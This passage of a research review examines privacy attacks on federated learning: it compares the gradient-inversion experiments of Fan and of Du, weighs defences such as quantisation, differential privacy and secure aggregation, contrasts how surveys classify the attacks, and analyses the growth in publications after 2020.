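| CIFAR-10 photographs | 23.06 | 11.26 | 19.83 | 10.01 |
| ImageNet photographs | 20.07 | 16.26 | 19.01 | 12.96 |
| Skin lesions | 23.35 | 14.54 | 22.16 | 11.47 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 18.40 | 11.33 | 16.06 | 10.27 |

Local training weakened FedLeak too. On the tissue images, PSNR fell from 18.40 after one step to 15.57 after four and 13.55 after 12, which was one pass over a client's 200 images. Three volunteers compared those last reconstructions with the originals and judged that 20.4% showed largely the same content, against 0.35% for the best earlier attack. Fan and colleagues matched each original with the reconstruction most similar to it. This raises any attack's score when the images look alike, but the earlier attack had the same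 advantage and still scored close to zero.

The FedLeak paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its measurements. The paper argues that probably only one batch produces a given gradient, because a model has far more parameters than a batch has pixel values. That comparison holds for the paper's example of handwritten digits. But its ResNet-10 has about 4.9 million parameters, while 64 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels have 9.6 million values, and a client that takes 12 steps on batches of 16 uses 28.9 million values. In these cases, Du's proof that other batches share the same gradient applies, so FedLeak must be relying partly on its assumptions about what natural images look like.

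### Where the two sides disagree

The next table compares the two sets of experiments on Fan's eight factors.

| Factor | Du and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1 to 100 | 16 to 64 |
| Model | Mostly ResNet-18, nine networks for training stage | Mostly ResNet-10, plus seven others |
| Data | CIFAR and ImageNet | Digits, CIFAR, ImageNet and two medical sets |
| Stage of attack | Every round of 100 | Six rounds, up to the 10,000th |
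| Starting weights | Mostly random | Mostly pretrained |
| Extra information | Batch statistics or a trained generator in some tests | None about the data |
| Local steps | 1 to 10, on batches of 4 or 8 | 1 to 12, on batches of 16 |
| Defences | Quantisation, sparsification, clipping, noise | Quantisation, three methods that alter selected entries, noise |

Fan's and Du's groups agree that the older attacks fail and that each additional local step makes reconstruction harder. Fan and colleagues ran three of the older attacks on the tissue images, and none scored above 11.33 decibels for any number of local steps. Du's results are therefore sound for the attacks tested, but they do not set an upper limit on what a better search can recover.

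Studies differ over which reconstructions count as harmful. FedLeak's reconstructions after 12 steps had an LPIPS of 0.345, which is unrecognisable by Du's threshold of 0.1, but volunteers recognised a fifth of them. Du's tests of local training used 32 × 32 images, for which LPIPS may behave differently. Guo and colleagues ran Geiping's attack on FedAvg clients with CIFAR-100 images, and PSNR was between 11.5 and 15.2 decibels when the server knew all the training settings. They called these results unsatisfactory, but on Fan's scale 10 to 15 decibels is a medium risk and 15 to 20 is a high one.

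Guo's results also conflict with Du's finding that knowing the client's settings hardly matters. When the client trained for one pass over its data in batches of 16, PSNR was 14.50 if the server simulated that training exactly and 11.57 if it treated the whole update as one gradient.

The learning rate is not among Fan's eight factors, but it may explain much of the difference in results. Fan's clients used 0.0001, while most of Zhu's used 0.1, at which the model changes much more with each step. Geiping's attack had already worked with 100 steps at the lower rate and failed at the higher one. The low rate is plausible for a pretrained model, since Fan's reached about 85% accuracy on the tissue images with 12 local steps. But a model trained from scratch usually needs a higher rate, and nobody has shown that FedLeak works in that setting. FedLeak also hasn't been tested on long local training,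 though a hospital with 5,000 scans would take more than 300 steps in one pass with batches of 16.

The experiments also conflict on whether larger models protect the data. Guo and colleagues found that deeper networks do, and that a single image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from a ResNet-18. FedLeak, however, reconstructed tissue images better from a larger model, with PSNR rising from 17.73 for a ResNet-10 to 18.92 for a ResNet-34. A larger model gives the attacker more equations but makes the optimization harder, so both results could be right for the attacks that produced them. Guo and colleagues' advice to choose a more complicated network is therefore risky, because the network may stop protecting the client once attackers have better optimization methods.

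Fan's averages don't show how well FedLeak works late in training, but the first round alone can't account for them. If the five later attacks had each scored 10 decibels, the first would have needed about 60 for the average to reach 18.4.

Both groups tested only passive gradient matching on images, so Du's general conclusion goes beyond the evidence. *DAGER* recovered most of a client's text even after 40 local steps, and the peeling attack of 2026 could recover most of a large batch of photographs exactly. Du and colleagues argue that language models are hard targets because their training batches can contain millions of tokens and clients often send only part of the gradient. The argument about batch size applies to training a model such as GPT-3 from scratch, but a client that fine-tunes a model on its own documents uses far smaller batches. The argument about partial gradients is stronger,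 since narrow adapters do block the passive span test.

### What defences cost

Quantisation is the least burdensome defence that Du and colleagues found, but FedLeak was harder to stop. On the tissue images with one local step, only quantisation, out of four defences, pushed PSNR below 10 decibels. It left the model with 10% accuracy, below the roughly 20% expected from guessing among the five classes, so the model had learned nothing useful. Fan and colleagues tried 1, 4, 8 and more bits, but not the two bits that worked for Du, and they used different data. With 12 local steps, the defences could reach 10 decibels while keeping about 50% accuracy.

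Local training on its own gave a better tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. Going from one step to 12 lowered PSNR from about 18 to 13.5 decibels, while the model's accuracy fell only from about 90% to 85%. Local training also reduces communication.

Fan's results cast doubt on sparsification as a defence. An attacker who saw only the largest 20% of the gradient's entries did about as well as one who saw them all, while the smallest 20% revealed very little. Sparsification keeps the largest entries, so it still sends the part that FedLeak needs. It did work against the older attacks in most of Du's tests, but Du and colleagues also tried an attack designed to cope with altered gradients. On CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, that attack scored an LPIPS of 0.091 against sparsification, low enough to meet their threshold for a recognisable image.

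Fan and colleagues tested FedLeak against differential privacy, combining clipping and noise with a method that removes some of the gradient's entries. FedLeak still recovered some content at ε = 1,000 and failed only at ε = 100 or below. A privacy budget of 100 gives no useful formal guarantee, so the protection came from the amount of noise and might not hold against a better attack. Stricter budgets greatly reduce accuracy. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet reached only about 10% accuracy at ε = 71.

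Secure aggregation was the most effective defense against FedLeak. When the server saw only the sum of two clients' updates, the attack became much weaker, and with three clients (576 images in total) it failed. Secure aggregation doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it is slow. Fan and colleagues report that each round took an extra 702 seconds per client and 794 seconds on the server, compared with 2.6 seconds for local training. These times are for one small model and one protocol. They suggest encrypting only the largest 80% of the entries in each update, which would save about a fifth of the work. Neither full nor partial encryption protects clients from a malicious server.

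Guo and colleagues recommend that clients use larger batches, take several local steps, and check each model they receive for signs of tampering. They consider attacks by malicious servers impractical because these checks would reveal the tampering, but that holds only if clients run them.

### What federations use in practice

Fan and colleagues drew their typical settings mainly from published medical projects. In one review of 89 such papers, 45 started from random weights and seven from pretrained ones, and only six used differential privacy. In another review, 35 of 47 medical papers used convolutional networks. Papers that give a batch size mostly report 16 to 64, and clients usually take one local step or make one pass over their data. FedLeak's main tests used common batch sizes but started from pretrained weights, which are rarer and harder to attack.

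These figures describe research projects at hospitals and universities. A company's keyboard or voice service may differ in almost every respect, including its defences, the size of its models and how often a device takes part. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* notes that Google's keyboard used a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, while only two of the 48 papers it sampled attacked that type of model. Results on small photographs are therefore a poor guide to what such a service would leak.

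Du, Fan, Guo and Zhu all simulated their clients with public datasets, so their experiments show what an attacker could recover under given settings, not that anyone has attacked a federation in use. Incident records might not show whether such attacks have happened, because an honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and its clients would see nothing unusual.

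## How surveys have classified the attacks

Some of the disagreement over how well attacks work comes from how researchers group them. Surveys have classified the same attacks by what the attacker learns, who the attacker is, how the attack works, and what the attacker needs to know or be able to do.

### By what the attacker learns

By 2019, researchers had published attacks with four goals. Nasr's attack tested for membership, Melis's main attack inferred properties, Hitaj's produced images typical of a class, and *Deep Leakage from Gradients* reconstructed records. Surveys from 2020 and 2021 had few other kinds of attack to classify. Bai and colleagues list five surveys from those years, and none of them covers membership attacks that follow a record's scores over many rounds.

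*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still uses the four attack goals. It groups membership, property and class inference together and treats reconstruction separately.

Classifying attacks by goal is most useful to the people who hold the data. Membership inference may be the greatest threat to a clinic that treats only one disease, and reconstruction may be the greatest threat to a hospital that trains on scans. The goal also determines how to measure success, because a true-positive rate doesn't measure the quality of a reconstructed image.

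An attack's goal is a poor guide to its difficulty. Raj and colleagues' overview describes inference attacks as taking many rounds and needing additional knowledge, and reconstruction attacks as needing no additional knowledge. Both rules have exceptions, since Deng's membership test uses one gradient from one round and Jeon's reconstruction attack needs a generator trained on similar images. The boundaries between goals can also depend on the data, as in Hitaj's face experiment, where each class was one person.

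### By who attacks

Shi and colleagues found that earlier surveys had concentrated on honest-but-curious servers, so in 2024 they classified gradient inversion attacks by whether the attacker is an honest-but-curious server, a malicious server or a malicious client. This division helps in choosing a defence. For example, clients can inspect the model for signs of a malicious server, but an honest-but-curious server leaves no such signs.

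The malicious-client class contains only one attack, which Wei and colleagues published in 2023. The client trains its local model to do badly on a chosen class and uploads the result, adjusted to resemble an ordinary update. The shared model should then produce larger gradients for that class when other clients train the model. The malicious client computes the combined update from successive versions of the shared model and runs gradient matching on it.

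An attacker can also act as both server and client. In another 2023 attack, by Boenisch and colleagues, a malicious server fills a round with fake clients it controls, leaving one real victim. The server knows what the fake clients sent, so secure aggregation no longer hides the victim's update. The attack also weakens differential privacy when clients share the task of adding noise. If 101 clients take part, each adds a hundredth of the noise variance that the guarantee requires. The fake clients add none, so the noise on the victim's update has a tenth of the intended standard deviation.

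Shi and colleagues further divide attacks by malicious participants according to how they extract one contribution from a sum. In gradient sparsification, which includes Fowl's bins and Boenisch's trap weights, the server arranges for most records to contribute nothing to certain gradients. In gradient isolation, the server singles out one client, for instance by sending different models to different clients. The two categories differ mainly in whether the server separates records or clients, but they overlap, because Pasquini's isolation attack makes every other client's gradient zero.

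*SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), a "systematisation of knowledge" survey of 107 publications, classifies attacks by the attacker's role and knowledge. It defines eight threat models, lettered A to H. A passive server may or may not have auxiliary knowledge, and an active server may or may not have surrogate data, meaning data that resemble the client's. Separating these cases makes comparisons fairer, since an attack that uses a trained generator should do better than one without it. In models A to E, attackers can only approximate the data, and Carletti and colleagues warn that the usual image-similarity scores often underestimate the privacy risk there.

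*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) divides active attacks into handcrafted and learned ones. In a handcrafted attack, such as Wen's, the attacker designs the changes to the model directly. In a learned attack, the attacker uses training to find changes that make the model leak.

Surveys also define outsiders differently. Bai and colleagues define an outsider as an eavesdropper who intercepts updates during training, while *SoK: Challenges in Tabular Membership Inference Attacks* (Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for someone who has only the finished model. Results for the two are not comparable, because an eavesdropper may see one client's update in every round.

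### By method

According to Du and colleagues, earlier surveys of gradient inversion used two classes of method, optimisation-based and analytic. In 2025, both Guo and colleagues and Carletti and colleagues used three:

- **Optimisation-based** attacks search for data whose gradient matches the client's.
- **Generation-based** attacks use a generative model to produce the data.
- **Analytic** attacks solve equations for the data.

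Both surveys subdivide the generation-based class by whether the attacker searches for the generator's input code, adjusts the generator's parameters, or trains a network that turns gradients directly into data. Jeon's attack does the first two, one after the other. Learning to Invert does the third. The attacker computes gradients for records it already has, trains a network to recover the records from those gradients, and applies the network to the client's gradient.

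Du and colleagues classify attacks that search with a generator as optimisation-based, because these attacks still minimise the distance between gradients. But a separate class makes it clearer that the attacker needs suitable data to train the generator. Learning to Invert does not fit their definition of an optimisation-based attack, because it does not search for a matching gradient.

Sorting attacks by method helps predict what will weaken them. Larger batches make the search harder for optimisation-based attacks, attacks that use a generator produce the wrong kind of picture if the generator is unsuitable, and attacks that solve equations may need the model to have a particular layer. Guo and colleagues also judged how practical each class was, but they tested only one optimisation-based attack, Geiping's from 2020. Their view that this class performs poorly may therefore not apply to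 FedLeak, another optimisation-based attack, which did much better in its authors' tests.

The analytic class is the most problematic. Guo and colleagues define it as recovery by a malicious server and conclude that clients can easily detect such attacks. But R-GAP and SPEAR solve equations without altering the model, so they fit nowhere in this scheme. Du and colleagues classify R-GAP as analytic with an honest-but-curious server. The peeling attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi has both a passive and an active version. Du and colleagues also list a 2024 attack by Garov and colleagues that uses a malicious server and a generator, so an attack by a malicious server is not necessarily analytic.

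Even analytic attacks by malicious servers may not always be easy to detect. Carletti and colleagues say researchers long considered these attacks impractical because clients could detect them, but newer ones make changes that are harder to notice.

Surveys have placed the Cocktail Party attack in different classes because, in a convolutional network, it first separates the mixed records and then searches for the images. Guo and colleagues call it optimisation-based, while Shi and colleagues call it analytic. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) groups it with attacks by malicious servers and excludes it from a study of honest-but-curious ones. That grouping is a mistake because the attack needs only the update that an honest-but-curious server already receives.

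These schemes also suit images better than text. Du and colleagues place FILM among attacks that search by gradient matching, although it builds sentences with a language model and never matches gradients. *DAGER* tests tokens one at a time against the gradient, without a generator or a malicious server, so none of Guo's three classes fits it well.

### By what the attack requires

Du and colleagues rank the assumptions behind gradient inversion attacks by how easily a server could satisfy them in practice.

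| Level | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gradient, the model, and the size and number of the records | *Deep Leakage from Gradients* |
| 1 | General patterns in data | Geiping's smoothness penalty |
| 2 | The approximate distribution of the client's data | Jeon's trained generator |
| 3 | The client's training settings, such as learning rate and number of passes | Geiping's attack on clients that take several local steps |
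| 4 | The client's batch-normalisation statistics | Yin's attack on ImageNet batches |
| 5 | The ability to alter the model or protocol | Fowl's bins |

The scheme classes levels 0 and 1 as easy to satisfy, levels 2 to 4 as strong assumptions, and level 5 as unrealistic because clients could notice the changes. It is useful for checking whether an attack's good result depends on advantages that a real server would not have.

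The levels work better as a checklist than as a scale, because an attack at one level does not need everything below it. Yin's attack uses levels 0, 1 and 4, and Jeon's uses 0 and 2. Du and colleagues list Garov's attack at levels 0 and 2 only, although they record its server as malicious, which should add level 5.

The order of the levels is also open to question, because level 3 may be easier to satisfy than level 2 in many systems. Du and colleagues say that a server typically doesn't know the client's training settings, but in the standard protocol that Bai and colleagues describe, clients receive these settings along with the model. *GUIDE* also treats the learning rate, batch size and number of local steps as known to the server.

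An attack with a low level may still be impractical, because the scheme does not cover conditions on the client's side. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* is a level 0 attack, but it worked on small batches and untrained networks with smooth activations. Du and colleagues examine those conditions separately, so a reader needs both parts of their analysis to judge an attack.

### Classes of membership inference

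Bai and colleagues classify membership inference attacks on federated learning by the evidence the attacker uses. Update-based attacks work from the models or gradients that clients and the server exchange. Trend-based attacks follow an indicator, such as the loss on a record, over successive rounds, so unlike update-based attacks they need a long series of observations.

Attacks that accumulate evidence from many updates are hard to place in a single class. Bai and colleagues list FedMIA in both classes, because one version compares gradients and the other compares losses. But the gradient version averages its scores over all rounds, so it too uses a series of observations.

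Bai and colleagues also divide attacks by what the attacker learns. A record-level attack determines whether a record was anywhere in the federation's training data, and a source-level attack determines which client held it. Suri's attacks fit neither definition well because they look for a person instead of a record, but the survey lists them under both levels.

Researchers have long divided membership attacks on centrally trained models into black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs, and white-box attacks, which also use its parameters. Pêra and colleagues point out that these classes overlap, since anyone with the parameters can also run a black-box attack. They therefore sort these attacks by the least access each one needs, either to the model's outputs or to its internals.

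The same idea is useful in federated learning, where the server and clients all have the parameters, so almost every attacker would be white-box under the older terms. Zari's attack needs only predicted probabilities, whereas Nasr's needs gradients. Attacks also differ in which of a federation's many models they need. Zari's requires a client's model from several rounds, while Res-MIA requires only the final shared model. A classification by access would therefore need to record whose model the attacker sees and how often.

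### A list with overlapping classes

In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) describe membership inference, gradient inversion, "reconstruction through inference" and GAN-based inference as separate threats. Their definitions show that these are not four separate kinds of attack:

- **Gradient inversion** uses shared gradients or weight updates to reconstruct private data.
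- **Reconstruction through inference** analyses updates or model outputs to reconstruct or infer information about clients' data, with gradient inversion given as an example technique.
- **GAN-based inference** trains a generator to produce samples like the clients' data, and the definition adds that the attacker can use this to determine membership.
- **Membership inference** determines whether a particular record was in a client's training data.

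Gradient inversion reconstructs data through inference. The survey also has a class called "unintentional data leakage", for attacks that aim to recover batches of data from shared gradients. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* fits the reconstruction, inference and unintentional data leakage classes. If the attacker intercepted network traffic to get the gradient, the attack would also count as eavesdropping, another class on the list.

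The overlap between the GAN-based and membership inference categories is less justified. Bai and colleagues describe membership inference attacks that use a GAN to create extra data for training shadow models, but the typical images that Hitaj's attack produces do not reveal membership.

The categories in the list overlap because they are based on different features of an attack. "Membership inference" refers to a goal, "GAN-based inference" to a tool and "eavesdropping" to a way of obtaining the update. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite work by Pasquini and colleagues under gradient inversion, gradient suppression, model inconsistency and membership inference. The number of papers in each class therefore depends partly on which labels the reviewers chose.

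They also compare the threats on four dimensions: passive or active, training or inference phase, insider or outsider, and one round or many. These dimensions are useful for describing an individual attack, but attacks in the same class can differ on them. Their table lists gradient inversion as passive and spread over many rounds, but *Deep Leakage from Gradients* needs only one gradient, and the server in Fowl's attack is active. It lists membership inference as a single-round attack made after training, but Nasr's attack and many of its successors combine observations from several rounds of training. The table has no row for "reconstruction through inference".

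### Five attacks in seven schemes

The next table places five attacks in the schemes above. A dagger marks a placement that follows from a scheme's definitions; the other placements come directly from the surveys. The method classes come from Guo and colleagues, the attacker classes from Shi and colleagues, and the threat list from Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues.

| Scheme | Nasr's membership attack | Hitaj's GAN attack | *Deep Leakage from Gradients* | *Robbing the Fed* | Source inference |
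|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Membership† | Class representative† | Reconstruction† | Reconstruction† | No exact class† |
| Attacker | All three classes, plus a passive client† | Malicious client† | Honest-but-curious server | Malicious server | Honest-but-curious server† |
| Method | None† | Generation-based, loosely† | Optimisation-based | Analytic | None† |
| Assumption level | 0 for a passive server, plus known members† | 5 without 0† | 0 | 0 and 5 | 0, plus the record† |
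| Membership evidence and target | Update-based, record-level | None† | None† | None† | Trend-based, source-level |
| Least access for membership inference | Model internals† | None† | None† | None† | Model outputs† |
| Threat list | Membership inference† | GAN-based inference† | Gradient inversion, reconstruction through inference, unintentional data leakage† | Gradient inversion† | Membership inference, loosely† |

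Hitaj's attack is the hardest to classify. The attacker is a client that interferes with training but never receives the victim's individual update, so it lacks part of Du's level 0. Shi and colleagues cite the attack among optimisation-based methods, but it does not match gradients, and it tries to produce a typical image rather than recover a particular record. They do not include it in their malicious-client class, even though the attacker uploads doctored updates.

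Bai and colleagues classify Nasr's attack only as record-level, which is right when the attacker is a client. When the attacker is the server, the attack is source-level by their definition, because it can show which client held the record.

Source inference starts from a known member, so strictly speaking it does not test membership. Bai and colleagues call it trend-based because it uses losses, but it can work by comparing different clients' models in a single round, without following a trend.

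*Robbing the Fed* fits most schemes, but its assumptions are harder to classify. The server has to estimate how brightness is distributed in the clients' images. This requirement resembles Du's level 2, but Du and colleagues list only levels 0 and 5 for the paper. In Carletti's scheme, its threat model would depend on whether a few similar images count as surrogate data.

### Which distinctions have lasted

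The distinction between passive and active servers has lasted best because it determines whether a client has any chance of noticing the attack. Gong and colleagues still used it in 2026, as did Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi. The boundary is sometimes unclear, as with the added position parameters in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*.

The method classes have blurred as researchers have combined techniques. Bouros and Liavas still search by gradient matching, but use equations from the network's layers to restrict the search. *GUIDE* adds a diffusion model to the Cocktail Party attack. The combined method separates mixed gradients, searches for images and uses a generative model, so it falls into all three classes. The paper reports up to 46% higher perceptual similarity across its tests, using a score designed to reflect human judgement. *GUIDE* has the same five authors as the 2025 survey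 with eight threat models and three method classes.

Researchers have also used some of the same methods for both main goals, membership inference and reconstruction. Lee and colleagues used gradient inversion as a step in what they call membership inference, and Deng and colleagues tested membership with the same span of the gradient that *DAGER* uses to reconstruct text. Such attacks are easy to overlook when each survey covers only gradient inversion or only membership inference.

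*Review of Deep Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2024) classifies each attack by method, attacker capability and target at once. Several labels describe a combined attack better than one. Wen's attack, for example, combines a malicious server with gradient matching. With both labels, an analyst can see that checking the model might reveal that the server is malicious, and that the matching step has the same weaknesses as any other gradient-matching search.

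## Growth in publications after 2020 and its causes

Surveys are also the main source of figures on the growth of this research. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues counted papers on privacy attacks by year and found very few from 2018 to 2020 and a marked increase from 2021. Papers on membership inference and reconstruction were especially common in 2023 and 2024, while those on gradient inversion and GAN-based inference peaked in 2024. Other counts confirm the growth but show that it began in 2019. Researchers have suggested many causes, but hardly anyone has tested them.

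### How the survey counted

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues ran 59 queries in academic databases on three themes: attacks, defences and software frameworks. After removing duplicates, they screened 2,002 papers by keywords, titles, abstracts and an "impact score", and kept the 217 that scored above 5.

Each point on the chart represents few papers. The survey lists eight kinds of privacy attack and the chart covers seven years, making 56 combinations. Even if all 217 papers had been about privacy attacks, there would have been fewer than four per combination on average, and many were about poisoning attacks (which corrupt the model), defences or software. One or two extra papers can therefore create a peak. The survey also cites some papers under several kinds of attack, so the chart may count them more than once.

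Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues do not define the impact score where they describe their method. If it depends on citations, it favours older papers. If it is a journal's impact factor, it may exclude conference papers, which made up half of the 48 attack papers that *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* covered.

The search terms may also have made the increase look sharper. All the survey's example queries contain "federated learning", but some early researchers, such as Melis and colleagues, wrote about "collaborative learning". The 2024 peak is partly due to timing, because the survey appeared in August 2025 and 2024 was the last full year it could cover.

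### Counting the attacks in other lists

*Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* and the survey by Bai and colleagues both list attacks with their dates, so the attacks can be counted by year. The next table shows those counts alongside yearly figures for federated learning as a whole from *Cloud Computing Review* (2026), which used Web of Science, a database of academic publications.

| Year | Privacy attacks, *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* | Membership attacks, Bai and colleagues | All federated learning articles, *Cloud Computing Review* |
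|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 2019 | 7 | 2 | 20 |
| 2020 | 16 | 3 | 198 |
| 2021 | 5 (incomplete) | 4 | 614 |
| 2022 | not covered | 6 | 1,224 |
| 2023 | not covered | 6 | 1,791 |
| 2024 | not covered | 2 (probably incomplete) | not covered |

The number of privacy attacks in the second column rose from none in 2018 to 16 in 2020, although Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe output in those years as minimal. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* is the better guide to the period because its search also included the term "collaborative learning" and its papers were checked by hand. The drop in 2021 almost certainly reflects the date of that search, since the survey describes most of its papers as recent work from 2019 and 2020.

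Of the 29 privacy attacks in that column, 18 tried to recover or imitate the training data. Three date from 2019, nine from 2020 and five from the part of 2021 that the search covered. This increase followed *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, which appeared in June 2019. Membership inference grew more gradually, with one or two more papers in most years up to 2022.

No list of these attacks is complete. For the years up to 2020, Bai and colleagues list six membership attacks and *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* lists eight, but only five have the same authors and year in both. Papers can also have more than one date. Bai and colleagues date Pichler's membership attack to 2022, but a later version is dated 2024. The series has at most six papers a year, so moving one paper to a different year changes the trend.

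Totals are weaker evidence of growth than yearly figures. The 107 publications that Carletti and colleagues reviewed date from 2016 to 2025, but not all of them describe attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the references in 37 surveys of AI security, and labelled 50 of the works that Carletti and colleagues cite as attacks and 28 as defences. Zhang found 40 attacks in the survey by Du and colleagues, which covers the same subject and appeared at the same conference, and 14 in an eight-page survey from 2023. These counts depend on each survey's scope, as the difference between 40 and 50 in the same year shows, so the increase from 14 to 50 in two years may overstate the growth in research.

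### What is known about 2025 and 2026

None of these sources gives a full yearly count of attack papers for 2025 or 2026. Research continued, with at least eleven new attacks by November 2026, including Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's peeling attack, Diana's verified attack on tables, ProjRes, NeuroImprint, MineGrad and Res-MIA. This minimum count cannot show whether output rose or fell.

Publication counts based on surveys will understate recent years for some time. Zhang's yearly counts for AI security fall after 2022 for both attacks and defences. Zhang attributes this to citation lag, since surveys take time to write and publish and so cite few recent papers.

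Searching a database directly avoids this lag, but the latest year is still incomplete. *Federated Learning for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a count of research on federated learning for drones, found 332 records for 2026 but ended its yearly trends at 2025 for this reason. The choice of search terms can also distort a total substantially. Of the paper's 1,185 records, 445 matched a term for "distributed" but none for "federated", and these included most of the false matches. A search for attacks would have a similar problem, since many papers on federated learning mention gradient inversion only as a reason to propose a defence.

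### Growth of federated learning as a whole

The simplest explanation is that research on federated learning grew quickly, which gave researchers more systems to attack and more reason to attack them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Learning* (2020) found 13 articles from 2018, 81 from 2019 and 50 from the first three months of 2020. *Federated Learning Research* (Farooq, Feizollah and ur Rehman, 2021) searched the Scopus database in October 2020 and found 476 documents, including 438 journal articles and conference papers. *Evolving Topics in Federated Learning* (Uddin, Mukta and colleagues, 2024) searched the same database up to March 2024 and kept 11,014 journal and conference papers, about 25 times as many.

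Farooq and colleagues searched for seven phrases such as "federated learning" and "federated AI", while Uddin and colleagues also searched for the abbreviation "FL", which has other meanings. Uddin and colleagues' first search returned 14,864 results, and some unrelated papers may have remained after they applied their criteria. But such papers could not account for most of the 25-fold increase.

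The Web of Science series in *Cloud Computing Review* has more serious problems. It contains 17 articles from 2014 and 2015, before Google coined the term "federated learning", so the search evidently picked up other uses of the words. The yearly figures add up to 3,887, not the 4,133 the study reports. The study is also unclear about whether the search covered all of Web of Science or only papers on cloud computing. These faults matter less for the direction of the trend, since each year from 2018 to 2023 has more articles than the one before.

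The number of attack papers began to grow in 2019, at about the same time as the field. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also found a clear increase in papers on attacks that corrupt the model, and poisoning was the largest group in 2023 and 2024. These attacks have little to do with privacy, so at least part of the growth must come from causes that affected federated learning research in general.

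Much of the field's growth came from engineering rather than security. The *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* published the most papers in Uddin's sample, about 380, followed by a communications conference with nearly 300. Farooq and colleagues identified privacy and security as one of five research themes, alongside connected devices, wireless communication, data analytics, and learning and optimisation. Many of the new papers may therefore have increased interest in attacks without presenting new ones.

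### Attack papers as a share of the field

Claims about why attack research expanded do not account for the growth of federated learning research as a whole. If attack papers stayed a constant share of federated learning papers, that growth would be enough to explain the increase. If their share rose, something else must have drawn researchers to attacks in particular, such as easier experiments or new targets. If their share fell, the number of attack papers could still have risen every year, but more slowly than the rest of the field.

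Each year's share is the number of attack papers divided by the number of all federated learning papers. It is meaningful only if both numbers come from the same kind of search. The table shows the result of using the available sources, which do not meet this condition.

| Attack papers | Federated learning papers | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 peer-reviewed privacy attacks up to 2020, *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* | 438 in Scopus up to October 2020, Farooq and colleagues | 3.2% |
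| 7 privacy attacks in 2019, *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* | 81 in 2019, *A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Learning* | 8.6% |
| 2 membership attacks in 2019, Bai and colleagues | 20 in 2019, *Cloud Computing Review* | 10% |
| 6 membership attacks in 2023, Bai and colleagues | 1,791 in 2023, *Cloud Computing Review* | 0.3% |

The apparent fall in membership attacks in the last two rows, from 10% of the field to 0.3% in four years, is mostly an artefact of how the papers were counted. The 2019 share is too high because Web of Science had only 20 articles that year, about a quarter of the number that *A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Learning* found by searching five databases and including preprints (papers that authors post online, often before peer review). Bai's list also includes work from outside Web of Science. Because that list is a selection for a survey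 rather than a full count, it may be incomplete for 2023, which would make that year's share too low.

The first row is the fairest comparison because it excludes the ten privacy attacks that *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* recorded only as preprints. Its result of about 3% is still rough, since the attack count runs to the end of 2020 and some of the counted papers may not be in Scopus. It is also a single data point, so it can't show a trend.

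If privacy attacks had remained at 3.2% of the field, there would have been about 350 among Uddin's 11,014 papers by March 2024. Zhang counted 50 attacks in the survey by Carletti and colleagues and 24 in the one by Bai and colleagues. Together, the two surveys cover at most 74 attacks, including some published after March 2024. Either the share fell or the surveys left out most attack papers. Both are plausible, and the published figures are not enough to tell which is right.

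A proper calculation of growth would need one database and the same rules for every year. Researchers would count all papers on federated learning, then those that also mention terms such as "gradient inversion", "gradient leakage" or "membership inference". The searches would also need to include older names such as "collaborative learning". Researchers would then read a sample from each year, because many matches would not present attacks. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* began with 756 papers that matched its search terms or had relevant titles, and kept only 48. Dating each paper by its first public version would prevent publication delays from moving it between years.

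The overlap between independent lists can help estimate how many papers they all missed. Up to 2020, the lists of six and eight membership attacks had five in common. If each list were a random sample, the total would be about 6 × 8 / 5 ≈ 10. The real number is probably higher, because well-known papers are more likely to appear in both lists. A similar comparison for 2023 would show whether the surveys became less complete as the field grew.

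### Shared code and standard datasets

Reusable code makes an attack paper easier to produce, because a researcher can change one part of an existing attack and measure the difference. The timing is consistent with this, since the number of reconstruction papers in *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* tripled the year after *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. Many later attacks also kept that paper's basic method of matching gradients and changed the distance measure or the prior.

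But few of the 48 papers came with public code, and 23 did not name the programming language or software library they used. A few shared programs could still have contributed a lot to the growth in publications if many researchers used them. Testing this would require a record of which papers reuse earlier code, which the surveys do not provide.

Standard image datasets also make experiments easier. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* suggests that researchers often choose handwritten digits because the images are small enough to train on quickly and common software supports them. The digits and the CIFAR photographs predate federated learning by years, so they cannot explain why attack research began to grow in 2019, but they probably helped the growth continue once there were methods to compare.

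### Privacy law and health data

Surveys often begin with privacy law. Bai and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act as constraints on data sharing that federated learning can help to overcome. Farooq and colleagues mention the GDPR along with American and Canadian laws. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and the Californian act in January 2020, so the timing is consistent with these laws having encouraged research on both federated learning and attacks on it.

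The connection between law and attack research is mostly indirect. Law gives organisations a reason to keep data where they are, and the more they rely on federated learning to do so, the more it matters whether the updates leak information. Bai and colleagues describe a more direct connection, in which someone uses membership inference to check whether a company has deleted a person's record after a legal request. None of the publication counts separates papers written for that purpose from the rest.

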